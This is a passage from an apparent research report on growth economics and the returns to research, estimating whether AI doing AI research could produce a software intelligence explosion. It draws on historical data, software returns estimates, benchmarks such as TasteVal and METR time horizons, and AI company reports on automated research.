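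The inputs to research also changed a lot while productivity grew steadily. Jones (2002) reports that researchers made up about 0.25% of US workers in 1950 and more than 0.75% in 1993. The share tripled in 43 years, which is growth of about 2.6% a year. If 1% more researchers eventually raise income by a third of 1%, as Jones assumes, the rising share was enough to add roughly 0.9 percentage points to annual growth.

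This is close to the 0.7 points that Jones attributes to research intensity in the earlier breakdown, which is more than twice the contribution of population growth. But the breakdown uses semi-endogenous theory to convert the number of researchers into income, so it shows how the theory would explain US growth and does not independently test it.

Roodman (2020) notes in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at a very steady rate. If population growth sets the long-run pace, income growth should eventually have slowed. Jones's breakdown helps explain why it didn't, since more schooling and a larger share of workers in research could have offset the slower population growth. They would have had to do so very evenly for a long time, however,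 and Roodman considers the steadiness of modern growth harder to explain than the acceleration before it.

### One accelerating curve or a few jumps

Economists disagree about how to extend the long-run record into the future. Roodman models the growth rate of world output as proportional to output raised to a power B, with random shocks. Apart from the shocks, this is the earlier equation dy/dt = y^p with p equal to 1 + B, so growth is exponential when B is zero and leads to a singularity when B is positive. Roodman puts B at 0.55, based on output estimates going back to 10,000 BC. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%, so the next doubling takes roughly two thirds as long.

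In the fitted model, output reaches infinity in a median year of 2047. Roodman points out that this conflicts with the laws of physics, and suggests that the projection is a sign of instability. Output might increase enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse if the economy destroys natural resources it depends on.

Such projections have a poor record. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar equation to world population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked in the 1960s and has slowed since. At about 8 billion people, Kremer's estimate implies growth of around 4% a year, but the actual rate in 2020 was about 1%.

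Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divides history into phases of steady exponential growth:

| Phase | Time for world output to double |
|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years |

In Hanson's model, the shift from farming to industry was only half complete in 2020, which is why output had been doubling more slowly than every 6.3 years. The model's average error was 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best single accelerating curve of the simple kind von Foerster used. However, Hanson's model has more adjustable numbers, which makes a close fit easier.

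Hanson then estimated that if another phase sped up growth by as much as one of the earlier transitions did, the economy would double every one to two and a half weeks. This estimate rests on only three transitions, one of which is from the evolution of larger animal brains to the spread of human hunters. The same method dated the start of the new phase to 1976 or 1996, but it did not begin in either year.

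Both models also imply faster growth than the world has recently had. Hanson's implies about 5.5% a year around 2020. If we ignore random shocks, an explosion in 2047 with B at 0.55 would require output to have been growing about 6.5% a year in 2019. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, an average of 3.7% a year. We would expect this shortfall if the demographic transition had weakened the old feedback loop, a change that neither model includes.

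If Hanson's phases kept arriving, each much faster than the last, they too would lead to a singularity, so the choice between the two views matters less for the distant future than it might seem. Roodman accepts that acceleration may come in episodes. Fitted only to data up to 1700, Roodman's model gave a probability of about 10% to output as high as it actually was in 1820.

### How much the ancient data can support

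Garfinkel (2020) argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that the data are too poor to establish a long accelerating trend. Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC appear to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Estimates of ancient output add little independent evidence. Hanson's output figures come from DeLong (1998), who calculated them from population estimates, including the ones Kremer used.

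Whether growth accelerated before 1500 depends on the population estimate for AD 1. In Kremer's data, which put the population at 170 million that year, growth rose from 0.04% a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1 to 0.06% a year between AD 1 and 1500. But if the population was 255 million, growth slowed from 0.042% to 0.034% a year. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who disagreed with much of Garfinkel's argument, accepted that the data could easily contain errors of this size.

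Kremer had argued that random errors would, if anything, hide the relationship between population and its growth. If an estimate is too low, growth from that date onwards looks too fast, which makes small populations appear to grow quickly. This is a fair defence against random errors, but it doesn't cover historians filling gaps with their own idea of how population must have behaved. Kremer replied to that concern too, saying that the historians behind the main dataset seemed to imagine population levelling off between major inventions, which would bias the data against his model.

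Garfinkel thinks that a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as continuous acceleration. Unlike industrial societies, farming societies got most of their energy from plants and animals, had few educated people and did almost no organised research. Garfinkel describes one account of the change, from the economic historian Robert Allen, in which population growth plays little part. Allen argues that expanding trade raised English wages, which gave firms a reason to save labour with machines, and that cheap coal made the machines worth running.

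Population grew faster between 1500 and 1800, before coal mattered much. But potatoes and maize from the Americas probably caused a large part of that growth, and such an exchange of crops could happen only once.

Christiano replied that a list of differences between farming and industrial societies does not explain why those differences all arose at about the same time. If they had arisen one by one, growth would have accelerated gradually. Garfinkel answered that one change may have triggered others, but admitted that historians' accounts of how this happened are not fully satisfying.

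Roodman objected that Garfinkel mainly tested whether the growth rate was exactly proportional to the size of the economy, which would make the exponent B equal to one. He pointed out in the discussion of Garfinkel's post that any B above zero leads to a singularity. Garfinkel estimated the same kind of exponent from population data up to 1700 and found a range of about −0.2 to 0.5. This range excludes exact proportionality but is consistent with both constant exponential growth and substantial acceleration.

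*A note on historical economic growth* calls the record a reasonable though ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. That seems about right for the whole period since the ice age, because growth is clearly much faster today than it was then. However, the data do not show whether growth increased gradually or establish that population caused the increase. Erdil and Besiroglu think semi-endogenous theory explains history fairly well, but they still give some weight to the view that institutions such as property rights matter more.

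### From more people to more AI workers

Davidson argues that AI could restore the feedback loop that the demographic transition broke, with AI systems taking the place of additional people. Because the earlier loop led to accelerating growth, Davidson writes that we should by default expect the new one to do so too if AI can replace people very effectively in both production and research.

The historical support for this expectation is a correlation across very few independent cases: one history of world population, a handful of isolated landmasses, and one demographic transition in countries that shared technology. Machines did not supply most of the research labour in any of these cases.

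The old loop also had an advantage that AI software does not share. When ideas get harder to find, Kremer's model no longer makes population growth proportional to population. The growth rate instead varies with population raised to the power

λ − β × (land's share of income)

Growth therefore accelerates when r (λ/β) exceeds land's share. If that share is one third, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people at the same income. In the software loop, a 1% improvement provides only 1% more AI labour, so r must exceed one for growth to accelerate. Population growth could therefore have accelerated at values of r too low for a software explosion.

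A closer parallel is an economy in which machines do all the work, both in research and in producing goods. Erdil and Besiroglu's condition for explosive growth in such an economy, r + b > 1, is the same as Kremer's when b is the weight of everything except land. But whether this condition held in the past, or would hold with AI, depends on uncertain numbers:

| Source of the estimate | r | Land's share | Does growth accelerate? |
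|---|---|---|---|
| Kremer, from ancient and modern growth | 2 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Jones's US figures | 0.32 | 0.33 | No, by a narrow margin |
| Jones's US figures, smaller role for land | 0.32 | 0.10 | Yes |

Kremer's r is about six times Jones's, mainly because they measure research differently. Kremer assumed that technology grew 2% a year while population grew 1%, which gives a ratio of 2. Jones compares growth of 1.3% with a research workforce that grew about 4% a year, which gives 0.32. Similarly, Garfinkel writes that estimating Kremer's model from more recent data may remove its prediction of accelerating growth.

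AI workers could multiply much faster than the people in the old loop, since a company can copy software in seconds but a child takes two decades to become a researcher. But the number of AI workers would grow only if someone paid for chips and electricity, whereas population grew whenever there was more food. Each new generation of people could also do every task that research required. AI workers would play the same role only if they could do all those tasks too, or if the tasks left to people did not slow down the rest.

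## Measured returns to research in industry and in AI software

The historical estimates of r in the previous section ranged from 0.32 to 2, mainly because economists measured research differently. Estimates also exist for single industries, where progress is easier to define, and for several kinds of software. These vary even more widely, again in large part because of differences in what counts as research.

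### How economists estimate r

The simplest method, also used for those historical estimates, divides the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort. It is reliable only on a balanced growth path.

The division gives only the ratio λ/β. An economist who assumes that researchers duplicate much of each other's work (a low λ) will also infer a lower β from the same figures, so r will stay about the same. Estimating λ and β separately takes many years of data in which research effort and technology did not simply rise together.

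### Chips, crops and the whole economy

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) contains the best-known measurements of returns to research. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the effective number of researchers. For the US economy, it calculates the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the earnings of highly educated workers, so that higher salaries alone do not count as more research.

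The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports that research productivity in computer chips fell by about 6.8% a year. Since chips kept improving 35% a year, research effort must have grown by about 6.8% a year, and dividing 35 by 6.8 again gives an r of about 5.

Across the US economy, research productivity has fallen by more than 5% a year since the 1930s, or by a factor of 41 in total. The β of 3.1 and the r of 0.32 in earlier sections come from Bloom and colleagues. Erdil and colleagues get an r of 0.27 by dividing productivity growth of 1.41% a year by research growth of 5.15% a year, both measured between 1948 and 2014.

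| Field | β, with λ at one | r | Research needed to keep growth steady after technology doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 5 | 1.15 times as much |
| US economy | 3.1 | 0.32 | 8.6 times as much |
| Corn and soybeans | 6 to 7 | 0.14 to 0.17 | 64 to 128 times as much |

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the whole economy, even though r is about 16 times higher for chips. Chip density doubled 20 times in forty years, while US productivity took about fifty years to double once. Chip researchers used up the easier improvements sooner because they made so many more improvements. The yearly fall in research productivity is therefore a poor guide to r.

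Medicine fits the general pattern, according to Relihan's *New ideas are getting harder to find*. Bloom and colleagues measured medical progress partly by years of life saved, which are hard to convert into an r. For publicly traded companies, they used growth in sales, market value, employment and revenue per worker. *Big ideas are getting harder to find* (2017) reports that research productivity fell in more than 85% of these companies, by about 10% a year on average. However, a company's sales can also slow because its competitors improve.

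The choice of fields depended on the available data. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but the research behind it ranged from electric generators to fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they could not work out how to count it all.

### What critics dispute

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a comment on the paper, questions whether a constant percentage growth rate is the right benchmark for judging whether research has become harder. A chip holds about a million times as many transistors as in 1971, so 35% growth now adds about a million times as many as it did then. There are 18 times as many researchers, so each adds about 55,000 times as many transistors per chip, and progress has become far easier in absolute terms. But the feedback loop depends on percentage gains, because AI labour rises in proportion to software efficiency.

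More seriously, Erdil and colleagues argue that the US data provide little evidence that research caused the growth. Productivity and the number of researchers rose so closely together, with a correlation of 0.974, that 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out, by the usual statistical standards, that λ is zero, which would mean that research as Bloom and colleagues measured it had no effect on productivity.

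A test with so little information could easily miss a real effect, so this result does not show that research had none. If λ is above zero, the same data give an r of about 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06. The estimate for the economy is therefore fairly precise if we assume that more researchers raise productivity, but the data do little to support that assumption.

Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue that average researcher quality has fallen because the people who enter research as it expands are less productive than those already there. Research effort would then have grown more slowly than the number of researchers. For example, if average quality fell 1% a year, research effort would have grown about 4.15% a year instead of 5.15%, and simple division would give an r of 0.34 instead of 0.27.

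Teresa Fort and co-authors argued in 2025 that growth had become harder to find, but ideas had not. They followed US firms' patents over 45 years and found that patents per researcher were rising, while output weakened for reasons unrelated to patenting. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas might just be harder to sell. But patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, because changes in patent law can alter how many patents firms file.

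If Fort and her co-authors are right, the low r for the whole economy partly measures how hard it is to turn ideas into output. AI that only found ideas faster would not make that easier. A low r could still be the right figure for forecasting economic growth, which depends on the ideas that firms put to use. This dispute matters less for AI software, because researchers can measure directly how much computing power a better algorithm saves.

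### Estimates for software

When AI supplies all the research labour and nothing else limits progress, software improvement accelerates if r is above one. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated r for computer vision and language models. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) gave a range for r for several kinds of software. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, Forethought, 2025) used a value based on computer vision.

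| Field | Data | Central r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Tests of new program versions, 2013–2024 | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers, 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | Number of papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | Progress in computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Forethought |
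| Language models | Number of papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Reinforcement learning (trial and error) | Authors of papers, 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Logic-problem solvers | Authors of papers, 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming (optimisation) | Authors of papers, 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | Erdil and colleagues |
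| Several fields | Doubling times and growth of inputs | none | 1–4 | Forethought |

The ranges from Erdil and colleagues and from Ho and Whitfill are 90% intervals, except for chess, which has a 95% interval. Forethought's ranges are broader judgements.

Most central estimates are above one, but the evidence is thin despite the number of rows. The computer vision estimates overlap heavily, so their agreement adds little. Outside chess, Erdil and colleagues had only one average growth rate for each field. Their starting assumptions allowed r to be almost anything from 0.03 to 37, and the growth rate for computer vision narrowed this to between 0.82 and 2.42. A single growth rate is too little data to check whether the idea production function fits these fields at all.

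Chess has the best data. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test proposed changes on a shared online platform. The program's efficiency grew 55% a year while the number of tests grew 23% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, but fitting the whole equation to 255 measurements gave λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and r = 0.83.

The two methods disagree because Stockfish was probably not on a balanced growth path. Under the fitted values, testing that grows 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only 19% a year, so the observed 55% growth would eventually slow. Other software estimates that rely on average growth rates could be too high for the same reason. However, developers may run more tests when the program looks easy to improve, which would distort the estimate. Erdil and colleagues could not correct for this.

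### Why research inputs are hard to measure

A count of language-model papers leaves out ideas from other fields. Modern language models use residual connections, which let information bypass parts of a neural network and were inspired largely by work in computer vision. Adding all vision papers would not solve the problem, because many have nothing to do with language.

Research input can also be measured at a single company, though this leaves out what the company learns from outside. Ho and Whitfill did this for OpenAI from late 2022 to 2025, when its spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave computing power a weight of two-thirds, based on its share of research spending, so total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year. These figures give an r of about 0.96, about half the 1.89 they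 obtained by counting papers.

Ho and Whitfill think the true r may be higher than such figures suggest, because research inputs probably grew more slowly in universities than in AI companies. If so, including universities would lower the measured growth in research inputs for the same progress, which implies a higher r. Narrow measures often grow faster in a new field because they start from a small base.

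### Why the scale matters

Progress can also look fast or slow depending on the units. Elo chess ratings are logarithmic, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. A program that gains the same number of points every year therefore improves linearly in Elo, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Ord warns that many measures of AI progress have this problem, and that researchers seldom discuss which scale is more natural.

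Erdil and colleagues converted Elo ratings into computing power, treating a gain of 100 points as equivalent to doubling the program's computing power. The same gain multiplies the odds of winning by only 1.78. If Erdil and colleagues had used the odds as the technology level, r would have been 0.68 instead of 0.83.

The threshold for acceleration also changes with the scale. When A measures research work per unit of computing power, r must exceed one. If A measured odds and AI did the research, the threshold in this example would be 0.82. Rescaling therefore cannot make slowing progress explosive, but comparing an r from one scale with the threshold for another can give the wrong answer about whether progress accelerates.

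Most estimates for AI software measure how much computing power it takes to train a model. But the number of AI researchers a company can run on a fixed number of chips depends on how much computing power each one uses once trained.

### Tadepalli's estimate of efficiency returns

Tadepalli applied this distinction to recent AI progress, with one return for AI's efficiency and another for its capability, meaning the share of research tasks it can do. Progress accelerates only if both exceed one.

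To measure efficiency, Tadepalli combined four estimates of the rate at which AI needs less computing power to reach the same performance. The last column of the table shows the returns each estimate would imply on its own.

| Basis of the estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Weight | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of running models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after removing hardware gains | 3.2-fold | 1/2 | 1.36 |
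| Computing power to train language models | 2.7-fold | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Computing power to train vision models | 2.5-fold | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Innovations that save the same proportion at any scale | 1.09-fold | 1/6 | 0.10 |

The weighted average corresponds to a 2.5-fold efficiency gain each year. Staff numbers at frontier AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year after late 2022. Tadepalli compares the two using continuous growth rates, where doubling in a year is a rate of 0.69. The rates are 0.92 for efficiency and 0.86 for staff. Dividing the first by the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

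The lowest estimate comes from a study that retrained older types of model with and without particular innovations. Most of the gains it found between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that help more as models get larger, and companies trained much larger models over that period. Companies could not rely on growing scale in the same way in a software explosion with a fixed stock of chips, so this low estimate may deserve more than a sixth of the weight.

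The choice of research input matters even more:

| What counts as research input | Continuous growth rate | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at frontier AI companies | 0.86 | 1.07 |
| The same staff and computing power for experiments | 1.15 | 0.80 |
| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 0.21 | 4.4 |

Tadepalli's main estimate of input growth is the growth of company staff, and the upper end of the range is the figure that includes experiments. The sector-wide figure is far outside this range. Using it would put efficiency returns well above the level needed for acceleration, but it probably includes many people whose work has little effect on frontier models.

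### From time horizons to capability returns

Tadepalli used time horizons from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, because no public list shows all the tasks in AI research and which of them AI can do. METR records how long skilled people take to complete software and research tasks, then tests AI models on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with 50% probability. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model takes.

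In METR's January 2026 update, the horizon of frontier models had doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, and every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli used the faster rate. Turning it into capability returns takes several steps:

1. Suppose a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and no longer task. The automated share is then the fraction of all research hours that people spend on tasks below that length.
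2. Suppose the remaining hours follow a Pareto distribution, in which each doubling of task length leaves the same fraction of hours in still longer tasks. Tadepalli estimates that 40% remain, so each doubling of the horizon automates 60% of the remaining human work.
3. The horizon doubles about 2.8 times a year, but some of this comes from larger training runs. Tadepalli attributes 46% to better software, or about 1.3 doublings a year. These would reduce the human share of research by 69% a year.
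4. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks, this raises the ceiling that human tasks place on research effort about 20-fold a year, or by 4.3 doublings.
5. Research staff doubled about 1.24 times a year. Dividing the doublings of the ceiling by the doublings of staff gives capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

The least reliable input to this calculation is the distribution of task lengths. Tadepalli fitted it to only 15 METR tasks, those longer than four hours with available human completion times. Fitting it to tasks longer than one hour implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 30% of the remaining work instead of 60%, which would lower capability returns to about 1.4. Setting the elasticity of substitution to zero would also lower them to about 1.4. With both changes, they would be about 0.5, too low for acceleration.

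The METR tasks also differ from ordinary research in that they have clearly defined goals and automatic scoring, and require little knowledge of a particular organisation. Ordering tasks only by length misses differences in how hard they are for AI. Choosing a direction for a project might take a researcher ten minutes, yet it could be harder for AI than ten hours of routine programming.

Ord compares the time horizon to an engineer's measure of how long a machine runs before it fails. An AI with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task tested, but it could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. METR's longest tasks take people about 16 hours, and METR warns against using them to estimate longer horizons. Tadepalli's calculation assumes that the same pattern continues through research projects that take people weeks or months.

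### What the 49% figure means

Tadepalli ran a Monte Carlo simulation to see how the uncertainties combine, repeating the calculation 200,000 times with randomly chosen values for six inputs: the growth rates of efficiency, staff and time horizons, the contribution of software to longer horizons, the distribution of task lengths, and the elasticity of substitution.

| Which returns exceed one | Share of draws |
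|---|---|
| Both, so progress accelerates | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The 49% figure is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. Tadepalli says it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, and other reasonable ranges would give a different share. The median for capability returns across the draws is 2.01, compared with 3.45 in the main calculation, because the ranges for task lengths and substitution extend much further below the main estimates than above them.

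The data also come from different periods. Staff growth covers the years since late 2022, but the price data that have half the weight for efficiency run only from April 2024 to November 2025. Most importantly, the model leaves out the computing power that researchers use in experiments, so a shortage of it cannot stop an explosion in any of the draws.

Efficiency returns are lower than capability returns in 80% of draws. This comparison does not depend on the growth rate of staff, because both returns are divided by it. Progress accelerates in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Learning the growth rate of efficiency exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about acceleration in Tadepalli's model, while the other inputs, each taken alone, account for a total of 24%.

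### Whether the estimates apply to AI researchers

All these estimates measure returns to research done mostly by people. With AI researchers, r could be different even if the estimates for human researchers were exact.

The largest correction anyone has quantified is for the computing power that experiments need, which would stay nearly fixed in a software explosion. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if computing power has a weight of two-thirds in research, their estimates of r must be divided by three. The estimate for language models then falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and those for the other fields also fall below one.

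That correction assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between researchers and computing power. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity at 2.58 when they counted all research computing, and at about zero when they counted only experiments at the scale of frontier models. More AI researchers could largely make up for a lack of chips if the elasticity is 2.58, but not at all if it is zero, so the data don't settle whether computing power is a minor constraint or a decisive one.

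Ho and Whitfill also doubt that the equation holds for very rapid changes in research effort. Economists designed it for economies where the number of researchers grows a few percent a year, whereas automation could multiply research effort by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation sets no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, but experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

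The value of r may also fall as software improves. Davidson starts from an r of about 1.7 and supposes that software could become ten billion times more efficient before it reaches physical limits. If r fell by the same amount with each tenfold improvement and reached zero at those limits, it would drop below one after about four of them. By then software would be more than 10,000 times as efficient as at the start, so a temporary explosion could still be very large.

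Other differences could raise r. Expanding a human research workforce may lower its average quality, as Ekerdt and Wu argue, but an extra copy of an AI model is as capable as the original. AI researchers could become more intelligent as well as more numerous. Ho and Whitfill note that there is very little evidence on how much an increase in intelligence adds to research, so the size of this effect is unknown.

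They propose experiments to replace some of these guesses with measurements. For example, a company could give research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much each team improves its algorithms. Researchers could also test whether improvements found in small models still work in large ones. If they usually do, a shortage of computing power would matter less. But testing this at the largest scale requires enough computing power to train a frontier model, which few organisations have.

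## Tests and company records of AI doing AI research

The estimates of r are based on research done mostly by people. How far AI has eased the human labour bottleneck depends on what research it does now and whether that research brings the next improvement sooner. Chan and colleagues think AI research may be automated before most other work because it is mainly digital, it has many clear measures of success, and automating it would give a company a large advantage over its competitors.

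### How well AI chooses experiments

AI researchers write code and run experiments, but they also decide which experiments to run and what the results mean, a skill they call research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of this skill with eight open-ended tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model and making a model resist hostile prompts.

The AI model under test only proposes experiments and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it on one H100, a chip widely used in AI research. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on the chip. Because every model uses the same coding agent, differences in the models' results should mostly reflect their choice of experiments.

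Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field, then attempted the tasks with the same coding agent and limits, but without AI help designing experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

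The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The highest-scoring model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. This is a demanding comparison because it sets the model's average over six attempts against the best of several experts. Each of the model's attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

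The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But their final scores, regardless of chip time used, have doubled only every 14.6 months over the whole period. The two measures can diverge because scores often rise slowly towards the end of an attempt, so a slightly better series of experiments can match the expert's final score many hours sooner. The three-month figure therefore measures savings in computing time, not how fast the results improve.

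Unlike much frontier research, every TasteVal task also fits on one chip and has a fast, reliable score. Frontier researchers often have to work out for themselves how to measure progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts the model was compared with had been able to see their scores.

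The experts were better at deciding whether a result was real. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model classify 540 of the tested models' final submissions by how original they were. None contained a component that was new to the research literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions, of which 72% combined published methods, 20% followed a standard recipe and 8% changed a published method. The test shows that AI can compete with experts at refining and combining known ideas. It reveals little about AI's ability to find new ones, because forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something.

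### How well AI judges research directions

TasteVal gives each model a problem to solve, but researchers must also decide which problems are worth solving. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave AI models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked them to choose one from each pair. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for random guessing. The score measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which project would succeed.

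Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) describes a test based on real work at the company. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher using Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's suggestion in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026.

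Anthropic chose those moments because the researcher's decision had room for improvement. In another 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. AI advice could therefore help researchers notice poor decisions, but an AI system that made every decision might replace good choices with worse ones.

### Trials with software developers

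Randomised trials can measure whether AI saves time in ordinary work. In a 2025 trial, METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon estimates, let 16 experienced open-source developers use AI on only some of their tasks, chosen at random. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

That result applies to the tools of early 2025. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), newer tools probably speed developers up, but the trial can no longer measure the effect reliably. Participants have to do some of their work without AI, so the developers who benefit most from it may refuse to join or may withhold the tasks it suits best. The trial would then underestimate the average benefit.

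These trials measure how quickly developers finish tasks, not whether they choose useful ones, and the 2025 participants were not frontier AI researchers. The trials also suggest that people can misjudge how much AI helps them, so companies' surveys of their own staff may be unreliable.

### What AI companies report

Anthropic has published several measures of how much research work its Claude models do:

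| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new code in the company's codebase that Claude wrote | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| New code per engineer per day | 1 ×, 2024 | 8 ×, second quarter of 2026 |
| Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26%, late 2025 | 76%, May 2026 |
| Speed-up that Claude achieves for a small AI training program | 3 ×, May 2025 | 52 ×, April 2026 |
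| Share of research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision | 1%, March 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |

The first four measures come from Favaro and Clark. They warn that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. They also caution against reading the 52-fold figure as the speed-up for real training, since the figure depends on how inefficient the original program was. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the same program four times as fast.

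In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 research staff to compare their output using its best model with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Favaro and Clark expect the true gain to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size, its wording and people's difficulty in estimating such gains.

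Some of the extra output also adds little to the pace of research. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one type of error. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would probably not have assigned anyone to them for four years, so they added less to its progress than four years of an engineer's usual work would have.

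The last row of the table comes from a September 2026 study by Favaro and Peter Wright, which Chan and colleagues cite. It divides Anthropic's research work into 378 task categories and weights them by staff time, so it covers much more than code. The share that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose very quickly, but about three quarters of the work still needed closer human involvement. With σ at 0.5, the weak-link formula implies that even unlimited AI labour on 26% of tasks would multiply research effort by only 1.8. The total gain could be larger because AI also helps people with the other tasks.

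AI has also carried out a whole research project at Anthropic, on how well a weaker AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the performance gap between training with weak supervision and training on correct answers. A team of Claude agents closed 97% of the gap in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

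OpenAI reports that it uses AI in nearly every part of the company, including to train, evaluate and secure new models. Google reports using AI in almost all work that involves coding, technical design or generating research ideas. These reports show how widely staff use AI, but not how much of the work it does. OpenAI has also reported that AI speeds up its research, but Tadepalli notes that each company publishes different statistics, with no common measure. Current models still clearly fall short on some research tasks. GPT-6, for example, fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

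At Anthropic, AI now writes code faster than people can check it, so human review has become a new bottleneck. Favaro and Clark also report that staff have far more new ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue. The theory predicts weak links like these, though Anthropic's automated reviewer may ease the review bottleneck. A retrospective analysis found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot site.

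### Why faster tasks do not speed up progress equally

A large speed-up on some tasks can lead to a much smaller speed-up in AI progress, for example if AI makes coding ten times as fast but researchers spend only half of their time coding.

1. A project that took 100 hours now takes 55, so each researcher gets 1.8 times as much done.
2. Research also needs computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power have equal weights, with an elasticity of substitution of one, and computing power does not change, research effort rises by the square root of 1.8, or 1.35. With λ at one, software then improves 1.35 times as fast.
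3. AI also improves because companies train models with more computing power. If this has contributed as much as better software and continues at its old pace, overall progress becomes (1 + 1.35)/2, or 1.17, times as fast.

A tenfold speed-up on half the work therefore makes AI progress only 17% faster. The table applies the last two steps to larger gains.

| Researchers' work speeds up by | Software progress speeds up by | Overall progress speeds up by |
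|---|---|---|
| 1.8 × | 1.35 × | 1.17 × |
| 4 × | 2 × | 1.5 × |
| 9 × | 3 × | 2 × |
| 12 × | 3.5 × | 2.2 × |
| 40 × | 6.3 × | 3.7 × |

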